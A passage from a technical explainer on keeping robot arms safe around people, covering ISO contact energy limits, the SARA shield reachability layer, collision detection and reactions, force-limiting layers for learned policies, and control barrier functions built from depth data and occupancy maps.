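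The pressure limit becomes very strict for small contact areas. With a limit of 240 N/cm² on the chest, a contact area of 0.1 cm² allows a force of only 24 N, and the 12 kg arm would have to slow to 0.05 m/s. Even this may not protect the skin. Thumm and colleagues report that Kirschner and colleagues, in laboratory tests on a substitute for human tissue, found the ISO limits too high to prevent skin damage when an edged or pointed object presses on a trapped body part. In a second study, where the body parts could move away, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher.

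A robot's links are usually rounded, but its tool may not be. In a 2016 talk reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot is acceptable when it handles a knife. A kitchen arm that follows spoken requests might pick up a knife at any time.

ISO 10218 also has a reduced-speed mode in which, as Thumm and colleagues describe it, any contact counts as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They object that a heavy robot exceeds the force limits at this speed and that the rule allows only blunt shapes. At 0.25 m/s, an arm's kinetic energy stays within the standard's 0.49 J limit for the hand only if its effective mass is below about 16 kg. The 0.11 J limit for the face requires a mass below 3.5 kg, which rules out even the Schunk arm. For a sharp edge on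 a trapped body part, Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.02 J, which would require a mass below 0.64 kg.

### SARA shield, which predicts the kind of contact

Thumm and colleagues developed SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis), a safety layer that works out which contacts are possible at each moment, so it doesn't need a single worst-case limit. It takes motion goals from any controller, including a learned policy, and runs much faster than the controller. In the physical experiments it updated about 167 times a second.

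At each update, the shield plans one short step towards the goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest. It then calculates two reachable sets. One contains all the space the arm could occupy during the step and the braking. The other contains all the space the person's body parts could occupy in the same time, assuming they move at up to 1.6 m/s. Both sets are enlarged to cover measurement errors and delays. If they do not overlap, contact is impossible and the arm may move at any speed. If they overlap, the shield checks whether the arm's kinetic energy is low enough for the contacts that could happen. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

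The permitted energy depends on whether the person could be trapped. The shield starts by assuming so whenever a body part could reach both the robot and a fixed surface, such as a table, or two links of the robot at once. It then rules out trapping in these cases:

- The gap is wider than the body part. For this the shield uses the measurements of the 95th percentile, which are larger than those of 95 percent of people, and the operator has to tell the system about anyone of unusual size.
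- Every point on the link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because the near end of a tilting link can rise while the far end swings down onto a hand.
- The arm's construction prevents the two links from closing on a body part.

Two stacked hands could fill a gap that one hand would not. So the shield combines body parts that might touch each other, adds their widths and applies the lowest energy limit among them.

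### The energy limits

If the tool is sharp, the energy limit for a trapped body part depends only on the tool, not on which body part it is. The limit is 0.02 J for an edge, 0.05 J for a wedge and 0.11 J for a thin sheet. The table shows the other limits.

| Body part | Blunt surface, trapped or free | Wedge, free | Edge, free | Sheet, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 2.0 J | 0.375 J | 0.9 J |
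| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 2.0 J | 0.375 J | 0.9 J |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.5 J | 0.2 J | 0.5 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.5 J | 0.2 J | 0.5 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.11 J |

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt surface, because the blunt limits, which come from ISO, concern pain, while the limits for sharp shapes, which come from Kirschner and colleagues' tests, concern skin damage. A wedge-shaped gripper that stays within its limit could therefore still hurt a hand. Those tests used dew claws, an animal's vestigial toes, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin responds similarly.

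The shield compares these limits with the kinetic energy of the whole arm up to the link that might make contact. It therefore does not need the reflected mass, which depends on a contact direction that nobody can know beforehand.

### The force and pendulum tests

To test trapped contact, the researchers drove the Schunk arm into a certified Pilz device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. A force sensor on the tool stopped the arm within 100 ms of contact to limit the lasting force. They tested four tool shapes on five simulated body parts, with five collisions for each combination, and none of the 100 measured forces exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the test shows that the shield limits the arm's speed correctly once it has the right position.

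To test free contact, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum and used the height of its swing to calculate how much energy it had received. They tried five energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J and pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, a range that includes the effective masses of a forearm and a whole arm. In all 145 collisions, the pendulum received less energy than the limit.

The pendulum test is weaker evidence than the force test. The pendulum can receive less energy than the robot had, especially if their masses differ or the impact is not elastic, so a low swing does not prove that the arm was within its limit. At higher speeds the pendulum received far less energy than the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the impact was not elastic. The test also stopped at 0.7 J, well below the 1.6 J that the shield allows for a blunt impact on the chest.

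### What each method costs in speed

To compare SARA shield with other methods, the researchers recorded six people for three minutes on each of five tasks, including stacking blocks, doing a puzzle and driving screws. The arm stood still during the recordings. The researchers then replayed them in a simulation where the arm moved back and forth between two places on the tabletop. The table shows how much of its path the arm completed with a blunt tool, compared with an arm without a safety layer.

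| Method | How it limits the arm | Share of path completed | Proven safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop zone | Stops when anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Constant cap | Never exceeds 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Continuous distance monitoring | Stops at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow zone | Slows to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of its base | 64.5% | No |
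| Reflected mass | Limits speed by reflected mass, as if every contact were trapped | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield without the trapping test | Applies the limits for trapped contact throughout | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | Applies the limit for each possible contact | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed zone did so badly because the tasks kept people close to the robot almost all the time. The study's setup even favored the fixed zone. The 1.17 m comes from a calculation by Svarny and colleagues, who added the arm's 0.8 m reach when they measured from the robot's base.

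The trapping test accounts for about ten percentage points of SARA shield's result. The shape of the tool made almost no difference because most of the possible contacts were free, and the result for sharp tools was 92.5 percent. The researchers repeated part of the comparison on the real arm, with a person working beside it and the limits set for an edged tool. SARA shield completed 93.7 percent of the path, compared with 55.9 percent for continuous distance monitoring.

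### What SARA shield needs to know about people

These results depend on knowing where each part of the body is. Thumm and colleagues assume that the system measures the person's pose with a known maximum error and delay. Their experiments used motion tracking, which they say laser scanners or depth cameras could replace. But a depth camera returns a set of points, and the system still has to determine which belong to a face and which to a forearm. If the measured pose leaves out a person's second hand, the shield's guarantee does not cover that hand.

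The shield also needs a map of every fixed surface that could trap someone. Factories often have one, and a laser scan can produce one elsewhere, but the map has to be updated whenever somebody moves a chair.

The energy limits account only for the robot's speed. Thumm and colleagues assume, as in most power and force limiting (PFL) methods, that people do not actively move into a harmful contact. Without this assumption, no speed limit would be low enough, because even contact with a stationary arm can exceed the energy limits. If an adult walks chest first at 1.6 m/s into a stationary arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the model gives an impact energy of 4.9 J, three times the limit for the chest.

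### What a layer without labels has to assume

The energy limits can be used to calculate how much slower a robot must move when it has less information about what it will hit. The table uses the Schunk arm's effective mass of 4.26 kg and, in each row, the lowest energy limit that could apply. Setting ½mv² equal to that limit gives the speed.

| What the layer can rely on | Lowest limit that applies | Highest speed |
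|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 J (edge on a trapped body part) | 0.10 m/s |
| Nobody can be trapped | 0.11 J (face) | 0.23 m/s |
| Also, no head is within reach | 0.20 J (edge on the upper arm or chest) | 0.31 m/s |
| Also, every surface of the tool is blunt | 0.49 J (hand) | 0.48 m/s |
| Also, only a chest is within reach | 1.6 J (chest) | 0.87 m/s |

A layer that cannot tell body parts or tool shapes apart has to treat every contact as a sharp edge against a trapped body part, which limits the arm to 0.10 m/s. With an effective mass of 12 kg, the limit would be 0.06 m/s. In Thumm and colleagues' simulation, a constant cap of 0.10 m/s would have let the arm complete roughly 15 percent of its path. That is more than with the fixed stop zone but far less than the 59.2 percent with continuous distance monitoring, which also needs no body-part recognition because it uses the same speed for every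 body part. A label-free layer therefore does better to keep the arm away from people while it moves fast, and to rely on contact limits only close to them.

A safety layer can get some of the missing information without recognizing objects. Geometry is enough to tell whether a link is moving towards a nearby surface, so that part of the trapping test works on anything. A designer can also pad the gripper, though the padding stops helping once the arm picks up a knife. For measurements on robots that cannot reach anyone's head or neck, DGUV often allows the same stiff spring, 75 N/mm, for every other part of the body. An ISO draft on contact with machinery in general goes further, grouping its limits by the type and frequency of contact and covering the body only up to the shoulders.

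The head remains the hardest case. DGUV's guidance calls for a workplace layout that rules out contact with the head, or minimizes it where that is not fully possible, and it prohibits any contact with the eyes or larynx. A factory can keep the arm below chest height and away from places where workers lean in. In a kitchen, a small child's head may be level with the counter, and adults bend over the counter to look into a pan. Unless something keeps heads out of reach, a label-free layer that follows this guidance has to stop the arm before any contact, as in speed and separation monitoring.

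Even a correct speed limit covers only the first impact. If the arm pins a hand while its controller is still driving it toward a point beyond the hand, the force keeps rising until the robot detects the contact and stops.

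## How does a robot notice that it has touched something?

A robot arm can detect a touch by comparing the load on its joints with the load its own motion should cause, or by using sensors on its surface.

### Measuring a push through the joints

An arm's motors have to hold up its links and accelerate them. With a good model of the arm, software can calculate how much torque, or turning force, each joint needs for this. Any difference comes from outside:

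M(q)·q̈ + C(q, q̇)·q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_ext

Here q is the set of joint angles, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. M describes how the arm's mass is distributed, C covers the forces that the motion itself creates, such as the outward pull on a swinging forearm, and g is the torque due to gravity. The motors supply the torque τ. The unknown is τ_ext, the torque from whatever touches the arm.

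Solving directly for τ_ext requires the acceleration, which most arms can only get by differentiating noisy position readings twice. The momentum observer avoids this by tracking the arm's generalized momentum, p = M(q)·q̇, which is mass times speed for all the joints together. It computes a residual r:

r(t) = K · [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ + Cᵀ·q̇ − g + r) dt ]

The integral runs from the start of the motion to time t. It gives the momentum the arm should have gained from its motors, gravity, its own motion and the outside torque estimated so far. If the model is exact, the formula reduces to ṙ = K(τ_ext − r), so the residual follows the outside torque with a lag of about 1/K. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) uses this observer to detect when each finger of a robot hand touches an object.

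The residual also shows roughly where the contact is. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that a collision changes the residual at the joints between the base and the point of contact. If the forearm leans on the cat, the residual changes at the shoulder and elbow but not at the wrist. The exact spot is harder to find. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint limb that moves in a plane. A contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the joints provide only two measurements.

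### False alarms and missed touches

In practice the residual is never exactly zero, because the model is imperfect and the sensors are noisy, so the software reports a contact only when the residual exceeds a threshold. Engineers typically set this threshold by moving the robot for a long time without letting it touch anything and recording how far the residual strays from zero, according to *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019).

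The threshold and K determine what the arm misses. Suppose K is 100 per second and the threshold is 2 Nm. A sudden push that produces 10 Nm at a joint crosses the threshold after 2 ms, and one that produces 2.5 Nm takes 16 ms. A push that produces 1.9 Nm never registers, however long it lasts. A larger K shortens the delay but lets more noise through, and *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that the resulting false alarms make a robot less efficient.

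Torque is force times lever arm, so sensitivity also depends on where the robot is touched. In the collision tests of *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, the KUKA iiwa stopped when the external torque exceeded 10 Nm. A force applied 0.6 m from the joint's axis reaches that limit at 17 N, a little under half the weight of a 4 kg cat, while a force applied 0.1 m from the axis reaches it at 100 N.

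The iiwa has a torque sensor in every joint. Other arms estimate the torque from the current their motors draw, which needs no extra hardware. But gear friction distorts this estimate, because the current reflects the load on the motor's side of the gearbox. A torque sensor beyond the gearbox measures the torque that reaches the link. The collision tests do not show how much this difference matters, because the arms also differed in mass, controller and safety settings.

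### Sensors on the surface

The simplest surface sensor is a bumper, a movable cover that closes a switch when something pushes it in. It detects touches only on the cover.

Pressure pads can cover more of an arm. Each pad of AIRSKIN, a commercial product used in the collision tests, is an airtight cushion with pressure sensors inside. A touch squeezes the air, and a pressure rise of 100 pascals stops the robot. The pad filters out slow changes due to weather or temperature. It also stays slightly inflated, so a tear lowers the pressure and stops the robot too. The pads on the UR10e responded to 2 N at the point of impact and to as much as 8 N nearby.

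That is sensitive enough for people, but may not be for the glass carafe. A 1 kg carafe with a base 10 cm wide tips over when something pushes it with about 2 N at a height of 25 cm, so it could fall before the pad registers anything.

Robot skin also detects contact only where it covers the robot. *DexSkin* (2025) describes a soft skin for gripper fingers that leaves a 66-degree blind spot around each finger. *ReflexArc* (2026) puts touch-sensitive patches only on the protruding areas of a humanoid robot that collide most often, so contacts elsewhere remain unprotected. Full coverage is also useful beyond safety. In *No Need to Look!* (2025), an arm searching a table by touch alone took 87 seconds with skin over the whole arm and 1,135 seconds when only its hand could sense touch. For the hand-only search, the researchers also had to make the force sensor less sensitive because long sweeps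 caused false detections.

A robot whose skin responds only to touch has to move very slowly, which is one reason Escaida Navarro and colleagues give for using skins that sense something approaching.

### Why the first blow comes too early

The spring model behind the contact limits also shows how much time a robot has. The force peaks when the spring is fully compressed, a quarter of an oscillation after contact:

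t_peak = (π/2) · √(μ/k)

In this formula, the time from contact to peak force does not depend on the arm's speed. When a 12 kg arm strikes a hand, the force peaks after 20 ms if the hand is pinned and after about 4 ms if it is free. Stopping the arm from 0.30 m/s within 10 ms would take a braking force of 360 N at the point of contact, more than the 280 N peak that the braking is meant to prevent.

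Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise describe a first phase of contact, lasting 10 to 20 ms, that depends on the robot's inertia and that feedback control cannot soften. Thumm and colleagues also conclude that stops based on motor current cannot soften this phase, and consider them useful mainly against lasting pressure.

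*ReflexArc* reports a faster reaction. Its humanoid detects a touch in the first reading from its skin, and the command to withdraw reaches the motors within 10 ms, before the first force peak. This may not lower the peak much, though. In the pinned-hand example, the force has already reached 71 percent of its maximum after 10 ms, and the motors still have to reverse the arm's motion.

The 2,250 collisions in the soft-skin study show that padding changes the timing. The table gives the average change in peak force compared with the same arm without a pad.

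| Arm and contact | Pad as cushion only | Pad triggers a milder stop | Pad triggers the strictest available stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, body part free | −40% | −39% | Not measured |
| UR10e, body part trapped | −6% | −10% | −56% |
| KUKA iiwa, body part free | −46% | Not measured | −45% |
| KUKA iiwa, body part trapped | −32% | −35% | −40% |

When the struck object could move away, only the cushion lowered the peak, and the sensor in the pad made no difference. A strict stop helped when the object could not move away, especially on the UR10e. This is probably because the pad can compress by up to about 16 mm, which takes around 50 ms at 0.3 m/s, so the stop begins while the pad is still soft, well before the hard part of the arm arrives. The two stops on the UR10e had similar reaction times, so the difference came from how the arm braked.

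A heavy machine has less margin for this. The study also fitted pads to a KUKA Cybertech, an ordinary industrial robot that weighs about 255 kg and has no built-in collision detection. At one location, trapped impacts above 0.30 m/s exceeded 500 N, the most the measuring device could record.

### Stopping, backing off and giving way

After the first peak, the robot has time to react, and its reaction determines how hard it keeps pressing. Škerlj and Haddadin implemented five reactions on a Franka Robotics arm. The last column shows each reaction applied to the forearm on the cat.

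| Reaction | What the arm does | Effect on the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the position it had when it detected the contact | Some pressure may remain |
| Admittance | Moves its joints at a speed proportional to the outside torque | The arm yields as long as the cat pushes |
| Joint retraction | Moves its joints a short way back from the contact | The forearm lifts off |
| Cartesian retraction | Moves the tool back 9 cm without tilting it | Helps mainly if the tool is what touches the cat |
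| Zero gravity | Cancels only its own weight | The cat can push the arm away |

Stopping is the most common reaction but can leave a body part clamped. In the soft-skin study, the UR10e usually bounced back after its milder stop. The emergency stop gave the lowest peak forces, but the arm then held its position and kept pressing, though with less than the 140 N allowed for a hand. The iiwa exceeded that limit in some trapped collisions even with a pad. An arm that retracts instead may hit something behind it, and one in zero-gravity mode sinks if it is carrying a pan whose weight its model does not include.

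Škerlj and Haddadin tested the zero-gravity reaction by driving the tool into a rigid surface 30 times, at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s. The software reacted once the force passed 15 N. The force peaked much higher but fell back below 15 N after 0.122 seconds on average. Changing the control mode took only about 0.01 ms, compared with 210 ms for the standard version of the widely used ROS 2 robot software, so nearly all of the remaining delay was mechanical.

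The arm then waits until somebody pushes it with more than 10 N before resuming its task. This is convenient for a person, but the arm doesn't recognize what is pushing it, just as it doesn't recognize what it touched, so a struggling cat might restart it.

A robot does not have to stop every time it touches something. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, covered a UR10e with 11 pads and used them only to detect which link had made contact. The software estimated the collision force from the link's speed and effective mass, and stopped the arm only if the estimate exceeded the limit for the back of a hand. At 0.6 m/s, a test task with three hanging buckets and a fixed force gauge took 8 seconds, instead of 14.5 seconds when every touch stopped the arm. When the arm did stop, it took a median of 0.22 seconds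 and travelled 1.5 cm after detecting the contact.

The method assumes that the engineer knows in advance which places could trap someone, and it applies the limits for a hand no matter what the arm has hit. In the kitchen, it would let the arm continue after a light touch that knocks over the carafe.

### Wanted and unwanted contact

A robot arm in a kitchen cannot stop at every contact, because it has to grip a mug and set it down in the sink. Its software can use the location, force and timing of a contact to decide whether to stop, without recognizing the object.

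Location is the most useful of these. In *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022), a learned policy controls an arm with a force sensor at the wrist. The momentum observer estimates the total outside torque, and the software can subtract the part that the force at the hand explains:

τ_arm = r − Jᵀ·F_hand

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that relates the hand's motion to the joints' motion, and its transpose Jᵀ converts a force at the hand into joint torques. Any torque that remains after subtracting these comes from a contact on the arm itself, where the task expects none. If the remainder exceeds a threshold, the robot switches to a controller designed for contact. A cat under the forearm would show up in this remainder even while the gripper holds a mug, because the wrist sensor measures the mug's weight and the subtraction removes it.

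A robot can respond to contact at its hand by limiting its force. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) sets a high limit on the commanded force while the robot moves freely and lowers it once the sensor measures contact, until the force settles at a fixed level. Timing helps too, since a gripper should meet resistance when it closes on a mug but not while it is crossing the counter. The robot hand in *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* detects a landing when a finger stalls under load. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) describes work that compares wrist forces with motor currents to distinguish accidental from intentional contact, so that the robot stops after accidental contact and yields to intentional contact.

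None of these checks detects a charging cable snagged on the gripper. The cable pulls on the hand while the arm is carrying something, when the software is set to allow for a load there. The pull is also weak. A 200 g phone on a smooth counter starts to slide at roughly 1 N, so it would fall to the floor long before the force reached a typical limit. The checks can also raise false alarms. If a robot deliberately braces its forearm on the counter for a steadier grip, a check based on location alone would classify the contact as a collision.

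### Force monitoring for learned policies

Many learned policies have no sense of touch. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance of two vision-only policies to their inability to perceive contact or react to it. When picking up a card, for example, the policies often lost contact while sliding or tilting it.

A policy can take force data as input. *TA-VLA* (2025) gives a VLA the torques measured at the joints. At low speed, subtracting the effect of gravity from these torques is enough to show when a contact starts, its direction and its size. In *CR-VLA-Force* (2026), adding the recent history of forces raised the success rate on one task from 72 to 92 percent. A policy that has learned to use force may still misjudge it, so these results are more about performing tasks well than about preventing harm.

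A separate layer can also limit the force, whatever the policy commands. Many arms behave like a spring stretched between their actual position and the commanded one, so the force of a lasting press is roughly the stiffness times the distance between the two. If a VLA commands a point 5 cm beyond the cat and the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, the arm presses with 50 N. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the stiffness to as little as a fifth when the measured force gets too high, which would bring the press down to 10 N. This reduction step runs 1,000 times a second and needs no labels. A vision-language model chooses the starting stiffness about once a second from the images, the instruction and the measured forces.

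Zhang and colleagues tested the layer in simulation with three VLAs on eight tasks, such as opening drawers and inserting pegs. A trial failed if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The layer raised the average success rate from 9.86 percent to a still low 17.29 percent. The low rate without the layer suggests that policies that do well on ordinary benchmarks often press too hard.

*FORCA* (2026) applies the same 30 N limit to a robot programmed by an AI coding agent, and counts any trial that reaches the limit as a failure. That force is far below the 140 N allowed for a hand, but still about three quarters of the weight of a 4 kg cat.

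*ContactGuard* (2026) tries to act before contact. It uses a learned model to predict what the camera will record after the policy's next action chunk, and aborts the motion if the prediction resembles a failure. Its failure detector is trained on a small set of labelled clips, so it may miss kinds of accident that are not in the clips.

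## How does raw depth data become a limit on motion?

A barrier function lets the robot act before a touch, whereas contact reactions begin only afterwards. It uses a number h that is zero at every measured surface, and limits how fast h may fall towards zero.

### The limit in one dimension

For a control barrier function (CBF), the limit is

ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The limit lets h fall quickly while it is large, but not at all when it is zero. If the robot always obeys the limit, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt). This lower bound keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

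Suppose an arm moves straight towards a wall, h is the distance in metres and α is 2 per second. At 0.10 m, h may fall by at most 0.2 per second, so the arm may approach at up to 0.2 m/s. At 0.05 m, it may approach at up to 0.1 m/s. An arm that always moves as fast as the limit allows halves the gap about every 0.35 seconds.

Suppose the surface itself approaches at 0.5 m/s, as a person leaning over the counter might. When the gap is 0.10 m, it may still close at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the arm has to back away at 0.3 m/s at least. At 0.25 m or more, the arm could stand still.

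### The program that corrects the command

In three dimensions, h changes because the robot moves and because the surfaces around it move:

ḣ = ∇h·v + ∂h/∂t

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, which near a surface is straight away from it. The robot's velocity is v, and ∂h/∂t is the change that moving surfaces cause. For a commanded velocity v₀, the filter sends the v that

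minimizes ‖v − v₀‖² subject to ∇h·v + ∂h/∂t ≥ −α·h.

This is a quadratic program, which means that it minimizes a squared quantity under linear conditions. Computers solve such programs quickly. With only one condition there is a direct formula:

v = v₀ + λ·∇h, with λ = max(0, −(∇h·v₀ + ∂h/∂t + α·h) / ‖∇h‖²)

If v₀ already meets the condition, λ is zero. Otherwise λ adds just enough motion away from the surface to meet it. Take the arm at 0.10 m from a stationary wall again, with a command of 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. A layer that scales the whole speed, like the one Pupa and colleagues built for separation monitoring, would have to multiply both speeds by 0.4 to get the same result towards the wall. Scaling would keep the arm on its planned path, while the barrier filter does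 not.

### What the guarantee assumes

If h starts at or above zero and the robot always meets the condition, h stays at or above zero. This is a theorem, but it holds only under several assumptions about the robot and h.

The gradient of h must exist everywhere and change smoothly, or the commands will jump. It must also be nonzero where h is zero, because otherwise the filter has no direction in which to steer the robot away. The robot must follow the corrected velocity closely, and h must match the real surfaces.

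The velocity version of the filter also assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. An arm approaching a stationary wall at the filter's speed limit decelerates at α times its speed. If the arm moves at up to 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², as in the earlier separation example, α can be at most 2 per second. With α = 10, the filter would allow full speed until 0.10 m from the wall and then require braking at 10 m/s².

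Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, also give a version for robots whose acceleration, not velocity, is the command. It replaces h with

h_B = h − ‖v − v_safe‖² / 2μ

where v_safe is a velocity that would satisfy the original condition and μ is a positive constant. The subtracted term has the same form as the braking distance v²/2a. With μ = 1, an arm that is 0.10 m from the wall and moving at 0.5 m/s instead of the safe 0.2 m/s has an h_B of 0.055, so the filter treats it as though it had about half the space.

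### Distance to the nearest measured point

A depth camera or laser scanner returns a point cloud, and the simplest h is the distance to the closest point in it. Dai, Khorrambakht and colleagues built such a barrier for two four-legged robots in *Sailing Through Point Clouds* (2024). They enclose the robot in an ellipsoid and calculate, for each point, the factor s by which the ellipsoid would have to grow to touch it. If s² is greater than 1, the point is outside the ellipsoid. For an ellipsoid that reaches 0.5 m forwards and 0.25 m sideways, a point 1 m ahead gives s² = 4 and a point 0.3 m to the side gives s² = 1.44, so the point to the side determines h because its value is smaller.

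The method treats every point as an obstacle, whatever object it belongs to, so a single false reading in the air can stop the robot. Dai and colleagues assume that outliers have already been removed from the point cloud.

The minimum over all points also has kinks. When the robot crosses the line halfway between a carafe and a pan, the nearest point switches from one to the other and the gradient reverses. In simulations by Bahati and colleagues, a distance-based filter made the robot's path oscillate along such lines.

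Dai and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

h = −δ·ln( (1/N) · Σ e^(−h_j/δ) )

Here h_j is the value for point j, N is the number of points, and δ sets how closely the result follows the true minimum. Because the formula averages over all N points, h exceeds the true minimum by almost δ·ln N when one point is close and the rest are distant, as can happen with a thin object. With 10,000 points and δ = 0.01, the excess is about 0.09, so h could be positive even with a point slightly inside the ellipsoid. The designer therefore has to require s² to stay somewhat above 1.

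Another method calculates distances on a grid. *Grasping Trajectory Optimization with Point Clouds* (Xiang, Allu et al., 2024) does this from a single depth image to plan grasps. For each grid corner, the software finds the distance to the closest measured point, then projects the corner into the depth image to check whether it lies behind the measured surface. If so, the distance is negative, and the planner treats the hidden space as occupied. This is cautious, but it also marks free space behind a mug as occupied.

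### Distance in joint angles

An arm moves by turning its joints, and a distance in metres has to be converted into joint motion before the filter can use it. Long, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control*, measure distance in joint angles from the start. For an arm with joint angles q and a measured point p, their distance is

f(p, q) = the smallest ‖q − q′‖ for which the arm at q′ touches p.

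If f is 0.3 radians, no joint motion smaller than 0.3 radians can bring the arm into contact with that point. After one query, a planner can therefore treat every joint position within that distance as free of contact with the point. The gradient has length 1 wherever it exists, so it gives the filter a clear direction in which to turn the joints.

Calculating f exactly requires a search over arm positions, which is too slow during motion. Long and colleagues train one neural network to approximate f and a second to estimate how far the arm is from hitting itself. The barrier h is the smaller of the self-collision distance and the lowest estimate of f at any measured point. Because the first network learns the robot's shape and receives obstacles only as points, it should work for a carafe as well as for a chair.

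The network's answers are still approximate, and an earlier learned collision check shows how large the errors can be. *Object Rearrangement Using Learned Implicit Collision Functions* (Danielczuk, Mousavian and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on a million simulated tabletop scenes to predict whether one point cloud would collide with another. That network took 10 microseconds per query and was more accurate than the geometric methods it was compared with, but it was right in only 93 percent of 2 million queries. Unlike Long and colleagues' network, it learned from a set of 8,828 object models, so its accuracy may depend on how much a new object resembles them.

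Long and colleagues use the control step to compensate for errors in h and its gradient. They generate many samples of both by randomly varying the network's inputs. The controller then has to satisfy the barrier condition for every error distribution close enough to those samples, so it doesn't have to assume, for example, that sensor noise follows a bell curve. The researchers tested the method on a six-joint xArm6 in cluttered and changing scenes, using only point clouds from a depth camera.

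### From readings to an occupancy map

A single depth image is noisy and leaves out whatever is hidden at that moment. An occupancy map combines many readings. It divides the workspace into small cubes and stores for each one how likely it is to contain something, usually as log-odds:

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the cell is occupied. At L = 0 the probability is 50 percent. Each time a sensor measures a surface in the cell, the software adds a fixed amount to L. Each time a measurement shows that a ray passed through the cell, it subtracts one. The cell counts as occupied once p exceeds a threshold.

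Suppose a hit adds 0.85 to L and a pass subtracts 0.4. One hit raises an unknown cell's probability of being occupied to 70 percent, and three hits raise it to 93 percent. If the threshold is 80 percent, one stray reading does not create an obstacle, but two in a row do. If a cat sits in a cell for one second while the map updates 60 times a second, L reaches 51, and the cell needs about two seconds of passes to return to 50 percent once the cat leaves. Mapping software usually caps L to shorten this delay.

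For the banana experiment, Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to map a 1.5 m cube as about 3.4 million cells, each 1 cm wide. Their software projects every cell into each sensor's view instead of tracing each ray, and marks the cell as empty if all the neighbouring readings show surfaces well behind it. The map can update more than 60 times a second, faster than the sensors supply new data.

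The sensors also detect the arm, which the robot would otherwise treat as an obstacle and try to avoid. The software therefore discards every reading close to the arm's known surface, with a 2 cm margin for motion, calibration errors and depth noise. Wilkinson and colleagues note that this loses nothing as long as no obstacle starts inside that zone. If a cat is already pressed against the forearm when the filter starts, the software may treat its fur as part of the robot.

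### Solving Poisson's equation around the obstacles

An occupancy map shows only whether a cell is free, so its values jump at every surface and have no useful gradient. Bahati and colleagues turn the map into a smooth h by solving Poisson's equation:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f in free space, with h = 0 on every occupied surface

The engineer chooses f, which must be negative. The same equation describes the steady temperature in a room where heat is released throughout the air and every surface is held at zero degrees. All the air is warmer than the surfaces, and its temperature falls towards each of them. Likewise, h is positive throughout free space and has a nonzero slope at every surface, as the theorem requires. If f is smooth, h is smooth too. Bahati and colleagues prove that this h is a valid barrier for a robot that follows velocity commands.

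In one dimension, between two walls 1 m apart and with f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance from the left wall. At 0.10 m from the wall, h is 0.09 and its slope is 0.8. With α = 2, the arm may approach the wall at up to 2 × 0.09 / 0.8 = 0.225 m/s, close to the 0.2 m/s allowed if distance is used instead of h. If the walls are 2 m apart, the limit at the same point is 0.21 m/s. Near a surface, h therefore gives almost the same speed limit as distance, although h is not itself a distance.

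The two limits differ farther from the wall. At 0.40 m, the limit from the Poisson function is 2.4 m/s and the limit based on distance is 0.8 m/s. The slope of the Poisson function is zero halfway between the walls, so it sets no limit there, and the arm needs a separate speed limit for open space.

To solve the equation, the software sets all occupied cells to zero and repeatedly replaces the value of each free cell with the average of its neighbours plus a small amount that depends on f. A graphics processor can update half the cells at once in a checkerboard pattern. Starting from the previous solution saves more time because little changes from one map to the next. Bahati and colleagues solved the equation on a flat grid of 120 by 120 cells in 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds.

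In three dimensions, the number of cells rises with the cube of the resolution. Wilkinson and colleagues timed the whole calculation for a workspace 2.4 m on each side. The last column shows how far a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves during the calculation.

| Cell size | Time per update | Person's movement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 6.5 ms | 1 cm |
| 2 cm | 23 ms | 4 cm |
| 1.5 cm | 39 ms | 6 cm |
| 1 cm | 262 ms | 42 cm |
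| 0.5 cm | 2,059 ms | 3.3 m |
| 3 cm overall, 1 cm around the task | 8.5 ms | 1 cm |

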